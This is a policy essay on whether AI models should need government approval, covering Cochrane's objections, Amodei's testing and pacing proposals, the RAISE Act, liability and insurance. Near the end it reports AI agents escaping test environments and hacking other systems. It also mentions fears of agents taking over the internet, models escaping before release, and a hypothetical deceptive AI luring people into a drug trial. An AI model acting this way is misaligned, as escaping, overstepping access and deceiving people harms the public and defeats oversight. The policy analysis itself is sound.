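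If people learn about a technology mainly by using it, holding it back delays the learning. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this out, mostly for simplicity, by assuming that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate however many industries adopt the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company can expand a technology in each period, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in.

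For example, a regulator might let a company offer a new model to at most 10,000 people in the first year. If nothing goes wrong, the cap rises to a million; otherwise it stays there. A company that privately knows about a danger can expand more slowly than the cap allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that the right cap gives society the best guaranteed result whatever else the company knows, even if the company cares too much about the gains and too little about the harms.

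A speed limit addresses part of Cochrane's objection because it doesn't require anyone to foresee AI's full effects. His distrust of officials remains unaddressed, because this model assumes a regulator who wants only what is good for society.

### Who would gain from approval

Cochrane thinks large AI companies are using fear about safety to "squash open source and startups". He told Bourne that a company might spend $100 billion on a model that loses half its value in about six months, so it badly wants to stop rivals from building on its ideas. An approval process helps it hold them back because the costs fall hardest on small firms. If approval costs $20 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue will hardly notice, but a startup may never apply.

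His essay's historical evidence comes from industries such as airlines and trucking, which the United States began deregulating in the 1970s. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and granted none. The board controlled routes and fares, not safety. Congress removed those controls in 1978 but kept safety certification, and flying continued to get safer. This history is strong evidence against letting officials decide whether a market needs another competitor, but weaker evidence against testing whether a product is dangerous.

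Bourne suspected a similar motive in the AI company employees who signed *We Must Act Now*. Silicon Canals pointed out that these employees, including OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, signed as individuals and not for their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, which is better evidence for Cochrane. OpenAI, Google and Meta then opposed a 2024 California safety bill. That also fits Cochrane's theory, since the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train and would have spared their smaller rivals.

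Waiting gives companies another way to shape the rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a dilemma usually credited to the British scholar David Collingridge. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to control it well. By the time people understand the harms, businesses and users depend on the technology and resist control. Anyone who fears the political power of large AI companies should therefore expect that power to grow.

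### Approval and censorship

Cochrane calls the approval of chatbots "catnip for censorship" because chatbots pass knowledge from some people to others. He predicted that a regulator would begin by asking a new model who really won the 2020 election, or what happened at Tiananmen Square. China's practice supports his point. Since 2023, companies there have had to put public chatbots through a security assessment, and officials check how the chatbots answer political questions.

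His American evidence is less clear. He says *Murthy v. Missouri* revealed that the government had used threats to censor Facebook and X. The Supreme Court dismissed that case in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused their alleged injuries, so it never decided whether there had been censorship. Those officials also had no power to approve anything, though such a power would have made their requests harder to refuse. Cochrane also complains that chatbots recite the "party line" on vaccines, but companies did this without an approval regime.

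The danger depends on what the regulator is allowed to test. If a law lets an agency test only whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, officials have little excuse to ask about elections. They have plenty of excuse if the law only requires them to decide whether a model is "safe". Even the narrow law restricts some communication, since instructions for making a weapon are also information.

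### The dispute over "We Must Act Now"

The July 2026 statement said that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, with large job losses as well as gains in living standards. It called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics and build institutions that would "steer" AI toward complementing humans. It didn't ask for prior approval of AI or name any other policy. Nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

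Cochrane replied on X, "You must be kidding." He objected that policymakers were supposed to steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". In the podcast, he said economists who want regulation should first document a market failure, then show that the regulation would fix it. He said they should also consider how regulators fail, and that nobody had named the market failure.

Cochrane was right that the statement named no market failure, but wrong that economists hadn't named one. In 2023, Acemoglu and Lensman described one in which companies adopt a dangerous technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Their example was disinformation that is profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. But they assumed the damage rather than measuring it, so they haven't documented a market failure in the way Cochrane wants.

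Acemoglu helped revise the statement before he signed it, and he has long argued for steering AI toward tools that make workers more effective instead of replacing them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, reports that Acemoglu favors supporting such tools, rethinking how governments tax capital gains and wages, and limiting the dominance of big tech companies. Governments could do all of this without having a regulator approve models.

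Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, refused to sign. He argued that inventors can't tell whether an invention will replace workers or help them, and recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted the end of human radiologists, who are now in greater demand. Smith does want governments to act on AI's security threat. These positions are compatible because a regulator can test whether a model can break into a computer but has no test for whether it will raise wages.

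Cochrane told Bourne that he could hardly think of a government that had steered a new technology well. When Bourne mentioned the advance purchase of mRNA vaccines, Cochrane agreed that it was "a great one". Solar power may be another example, since governments subsidized it heavily and panel prices fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. In both cases, governments paid for more of a technology they wanted without having to forbid the alternatives.

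Cochrane's argument about jobs was historical. He said that 70 percent of Americans worked on farms in 1900 and that their descendants found other work. The true share was about 40 percent of workers, but his point still holds. Speed is a harder question, because the move off the farms took generations. Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organizers, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement that AI might give societies only a few years to adapt.

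Cochrane answered that the damage was not yet visible, with unemployment at about 4 percent. Bourne mentioned an apparent decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Smith found that employment among young adults overall was about the same as before ChatGPT. Waiting is fairly reasonable because a government can expand unemployment benefits after layoffs begin, though it would help to have the plan ready.

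### Two AI rules under the 2015 tests

Cochrane's tests for agencies in general can also be applied to AI rules, although the results below are not his. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does well on most of these tests. It requires frontier model developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

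The revenue threshold exempts startups, and a company can tell from its accounts whether it meets the threshold. Companies don't need permission to train or release a model. The attorney general has to go to court to impose a fine, so an independent judge sees the evidence. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue and too small to ruin it. The term "critical safety incident" is the least clear part of the law. Although the law defines it, a company may still have to judge quickly whether a model's strange behavior is serious enough to count.

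A government power to block risky training, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, could be much worse. If Congress created such a power without defining "risky", a developer could not know the rule before planning a training run and would have good reason not to criticize the agency. The agency might keep evidence about weapons secret. A successful appeal might also come too late. MetLife waited 15 months to win in court, and Cochrane's estimate of how fast models lose value implies that a model would keep less than a fifth of its value over that time.

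Congress could write a better law that lists the test results that justify blocking a training run, makes the agency show its evidence to the developer, and guarantees a court hearing within weeks. But someone would have to know in advance which results indicate danger, and Cochrane doubts that anyone does. A vaguer power would let officials respond to a danger that nobody had listed, but it would also give them the discretion he fears. The RAISE Act largely avoids this problem because it doesn't give officials the power to stop anything. A developer that publishes its framework and reports an incident on time can keep training the same model.

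## Whether AI harms can be corrected after they happen

New York's RAISE Act lets a developer report an incident and continue training, which is sensible only if people can repair the damage afterwards. Cochrane makes the same assumption about technology in general. He wrote in 2024 that looms, cars, airplanes and nuclear power all had dangerous side effects, that people dealt with these as they appeared, and that AI "will follow the same path." If he is right, approving models in advance adds little safety and has large drawbacks. But if some AI harms are too large or too permanent to repair, officials will get their best evidence too late to use it.

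### The gain-of-function exception

Cochrane's 2024 essay makes an exception to its own rule for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities, such as making a virus spread more easily between mammals. In a passage that Sooran reproduces, Cochrane accuses people who worry about AI of "narrow-focus bias". They will happily list the dangers of AI if asked about them, but if asked about the dangers to society, they will put war, civil unrest and pandemics first. He says that the world has "almost certainly" just lived through a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, and that "gain-of-function research was the one needing regulating."

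"Almost certainly" is too strong. Nobody has established where COVID came from, and even an escape from a laboratory wouldn't prove that someone had engineered the virus. But the exception makes sense even without COVID as an example. A virus copies itself, so one laboratory accident can spread it to every country, and nobody can recall it. Investigators may learn a great deal from the accident, but millions of people could die before they do.

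The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* traces the controversy to two papers, published in spring 2012, that described how researchers had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The US government stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with a special review. In *Caring, the problem within*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complains that the problem took 13 years to solve, and that the breakthrough was an executive order from President Trump that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not matched. Scientists had therefore recognized this hazard well before COVID, but governments were slow to act on it. That supports Cochrane's low opinion of governments, but not his confidence that there is always time to act.

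Writers disagree about whether AI is more like airplanes or viruses. The August 2026 *Washington Examiner* op-ed *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* compared AI to gain-of-function research and called for a more serious government response. After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, by contrast, the science writer Matt Ridley argued in *The Spectator* that the AI danger was "still fairly remote" and the danger from virus research far more immediate.

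Whether an AI harm can be corrected depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, it can hurt many people, but someone will eventually notice, and the company can change the model for every user overnight, which is faster than repairing a fleet of airliners. If a model helps a terrorist make a contagious virus, changing the model doesn't stop the virus from spreading. The dangers of pandemics and AI, both on Cochrane's list, therefore overlap. A company also can't withdraw a model once it has let people download the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

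Cochrane hasn't said whether his exception could cover any use of AI. He told Bourne that he worried more about "unknown unknowns" than about cyberattacks, which he compared to the dangers of early airplanes.

### Amodei's case for acting first

Amodei used to accept much of Cochrane's reasoning. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where unimportant requirements could use up 95 percent of the effort. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. This approach still waited for experience, but used compulsory disclosure to help people learn faster.

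He now thinks the time for waiting has passed, mainly because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed about AI's ability to break into computers. In Cochrane's aviation example, he thinks AI is no longer in 1910. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only on these grounds, with protections against political favoritism. This is prior approval, but much narrower than a general power to decide whether a model is "safe".

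Amodei's main argument is that AI advances faster than Congress can legislate. Congress can take several years to pass a law. Four years earlier, AI models could hardly write usable code, and by June they were producing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Suppose a new technology does $1 billion of damage this year and Congress needs three years to respond. If the damage stays the same each year, it totals $3 billion before the law passes. If it doubles each year, it totals $7 billion. By then, the law may also address a kind of model that nobody uses anymore.

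This is a different argument from irreversibility. A late law still helps with damage that would otherwise continue, but not with damage that is already complete and permanent. In June Amodei only hinted at irreversibility, when he cited Collingridge's dilemma about learning of harms "too late to easily manage them" and noted that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. His case would be stronger if he had said which of his four dangers he considers irreversible, since a stolen database and an engineered plague don't justify the same restrictions.

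Slow lawmaking is also a reason to be careful about writing rules early. *Law Proofing the Future* describes "ossification", in which agencies face so many procedural requirements that they stop updating their rules. A mistaken AI rule from 2027 might still bind developers in 2035. Amodei tries to avoid this by leaving the details of the tests to evaluators, who can revise them quickly. But frequent revisions make it harder for developers to know in advance what they must pass.

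Amodei (2026) went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed letting the government block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He worries about losing control, and a model could escape from a company's computers before its release. He also suggested a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. He wrote that such decisions should follow a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". MetLife had complained of such calls, so Amodei recognizes Cochrane's problem, but he hasn't yet described the process.

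Another of his principles would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with nearly as much access as employees have. In September, Amodei (2026) had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The comparison would hardly reassure Cochrane, who thinks those supervisors are one reason bankers don't criticize the Fed.

Amodei calls a complete pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". One admirer of Cochrane's work prefers a pause because he shares Cochrane's doubts about regulators. He expects governments to regulate AI badly, and he thinks an international pause would require less technical competence. An inspector would only have to find out whether a company was training a large model, not whether the model was safe.

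A pause would suit Cochrane's preference for plain rules over discretion, but it would also be the most sweeping restriction anyone has proposed. Someone would eventually have to decide when to lift it, which requires the technical judgment that the pause was supposed to make unnecessary. Cochrane also told Bourne that the United States could slow AI at home but not in China. He was glad of this because he thinks competition between countries keeps governments from turning the technology off.

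### When the company cannot pay

Liability doesn't require officials to predict anything, so it appeals to people who distrust regulators. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, while regulation has it when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause or when victims might never sue. AI companies know much more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability, but they could also cause more harm than they could pay for, which favors regulation.

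Shavell examined that difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, but if the developer is worth $10 billion, a court can't take more than that, so the developer expects to pay only $10 million. If a $50 million safeguard would remove the danger, society would gain $950 million from it, but the developer would lose $40 million and so has no financial reason to install it.

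The leading AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion and have more to lose, but this helps less than it seems to because a company that had just caused a trillion-dollar disaster would soon lose its value. If the disaster were bad enough, there might be no working court to sue in.

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks courts can solve this by making companies pay for disasters that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that tricks people into joining a drug trial it runs. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages for each victim, so that the company pays the $2 billion before a catastrophe leaves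 it unable to pay.

The jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never occurred. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate before anyone has seen how the system fails. This is a good reply, and Cochrane could use it too.

A bigger problem is that such a system may never harm anyone in a way that leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make up for this, the court would have to award $20 billion, which would bankrupt the $10 billion company. Weil acknowledges that his plan works badly if small disasters rarely come before big ones. American law is another obstacle, because courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the actual harm would be constitutional, and Weil's award is 200 times the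 harm. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice, but it couldn't simply overrule a constitutional limit.

Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. They doubted that liability could deal with very large harms, and worried that courts would adapt too slowly and that reckless developers would ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Weil agrees that courts may be too slow, and wants legislatures to write the new liability rules before any disaster. He also admits that some harms never produce a winnable case. If a company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and a nervous competitor then rushes out something dangerous, nobody can sue the first company.

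In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson is more confident in existing law. He writes that "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm", and thinks changes to the law should be rare and modest. This is reasonable for deepfake scams, since a fraud victim can sue whether or not the fraudster used AI. It is much less convincing for the $1 trillion case, because general damages law has never had a way to collect money that a defendant doesn't have.

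Amodei wants both regulation and liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. Combining regulation and liability is sensible because they fail in different situations. A regulator may overlook a hazard that a later lawsuit exposes, while a safety test can prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

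### Could insurance do what equity capital does for banks?

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, with larger policies for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't find an insurer, or raise enough money to cover the risk itself, could not release its model. Insurance would partly close the gap that Shavell identified. Suppose the developer in his example must buy a $50 billion policy. If the 1-in-1,000 risk is annual, a fair premium is $50 million a year, and the developer still has its own $10 million of expected losses. The $50 million safeguard now saves the developer $60 million, so the developer installs it.

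This resembles Cochrane's plan for banks. Legislators would set the amount of insurance coverage without predicting what might go wrong, just as they would set a bank's equity capital without predicting the next crisis. An insurer's refusal would also be less final than a regulator's, because the developer could try another insurer.

But insurance can't cover AI harms the way equity can cover a bank's losses. A bank with $100 in assets can lose at most $100 on them, so enough equity would cover any loss. An AI model can harm people who never dealt with its developer, and the damage has no such limit. All the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have roughly $700 billion to $800 billion in capital. They could not pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe even if they had no other claims to pay.

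Equity also prevents part of the harm, because it removes the depositors' reason to run. An insurance payment arrives after the harm and doesn't stop a virus from spreading. Insurance prevents harm only if the insurer charges careless companies more or refuses to cover them. To do that, the insurer has to forecast the risk, which Cochrane hoped to avoid by relying on equity. If it charges everyone the same, insurance may make companies less careful, since somebody else pays for the harm.

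Insurers have so far been wary of covering AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry didn't yet have enough capacity to cover AI model developers. Insurers can learn to price ordinary chatbot mistakes as claims come in, much as they did with car accidents, but they can't price a catastrophe this way because there may never be a second claim to learn from.

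The nuclear industry shows what governments do when private insurance runs out. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover roughly $16 billion per accident. The law limits their liability beyond that. Van der Merwe and his coauthors saw this as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to do the same for very capable AI, so AI companies should keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes. He is right that a cap would weaken their incentives to prevent those outcomes, but even without a cap they could lose no more than they own.

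### What Cochrane thinks of lawsuits

Cochrane opposes prior approval and admires courts, but he doesn't say in his own texts that courts should deal with harm from AI. In the conclusion that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, he says the government "must enforce rule of law, not the tyranny of the regulator." The rights he lists under "rule of law" in *Law and the Regulatory State*, such as the right to confront witnesses, protect a defendant from the state and don't establish whom an injured person can sue.

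He is also suspicious of what prosecutors do after the fact. In 2015 he listed "big vague laws, and politicized and arbitrary prosecutions" among the country's problems. In the podcast, he told Bourne that people could react to job losses from AI "in real time if and when they occur", but the two didn't discuss liability. He seems to have no worked-out view on liability for AI. This is a gap in his position, because if a company doesn't need permission or fear lawsuits, only its reputation and customers keep it careful.

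Cochrane's tests for regulation suggest which kinds of liability he might accept, although he hasn't applied them this way. A lawsuit does well on procedure, since both sides see the evidence and the loser can appeal, but worse on whether the defendant could have known the rule in advance. Nobody has settled what "reasonable care" means when a company trains a frontier model, so under Amodei's fault-based liability a jury would decide after the accident. Strict liability, which Weil favors, avoids this problem because the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil's punitive damages would probably do worst, because a company could not know beforehand what chance of catastrophe a jury would find.

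### The record in 2026

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

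Lawsuits may already have changed ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. OpenAI may have planned some of these changes anyway, but the timing suggests that a lawsuit can get a response faster than a legislature can. This is the kind of correction Cochrane has in mind, and it took far less time than the decades aviation needed, though it came too late for the Raine family. The state suits arrived more than three years after ChatGPT's release. They concern harms with identifiable victims and a defendant that can pay, so they are weak evidence about catastrophes.

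OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Cochrane could fairly point out that the companies found the problem and had time to respond. Amodei agrees that the most serious case did minimal economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the industry has months to act on this warning. Amodei sells AI, but he has little commercial reason to advertise that it could do this.

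Ordinary liability would not add much pressure here, because the victims of a nearly harmless attack can claim only small damages. Weil's plan was designed for such cases, but no legislature has adopted it. For now the response is mostly voluntary. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart in the AI race. A competitor might decide not to wait for the same reason.
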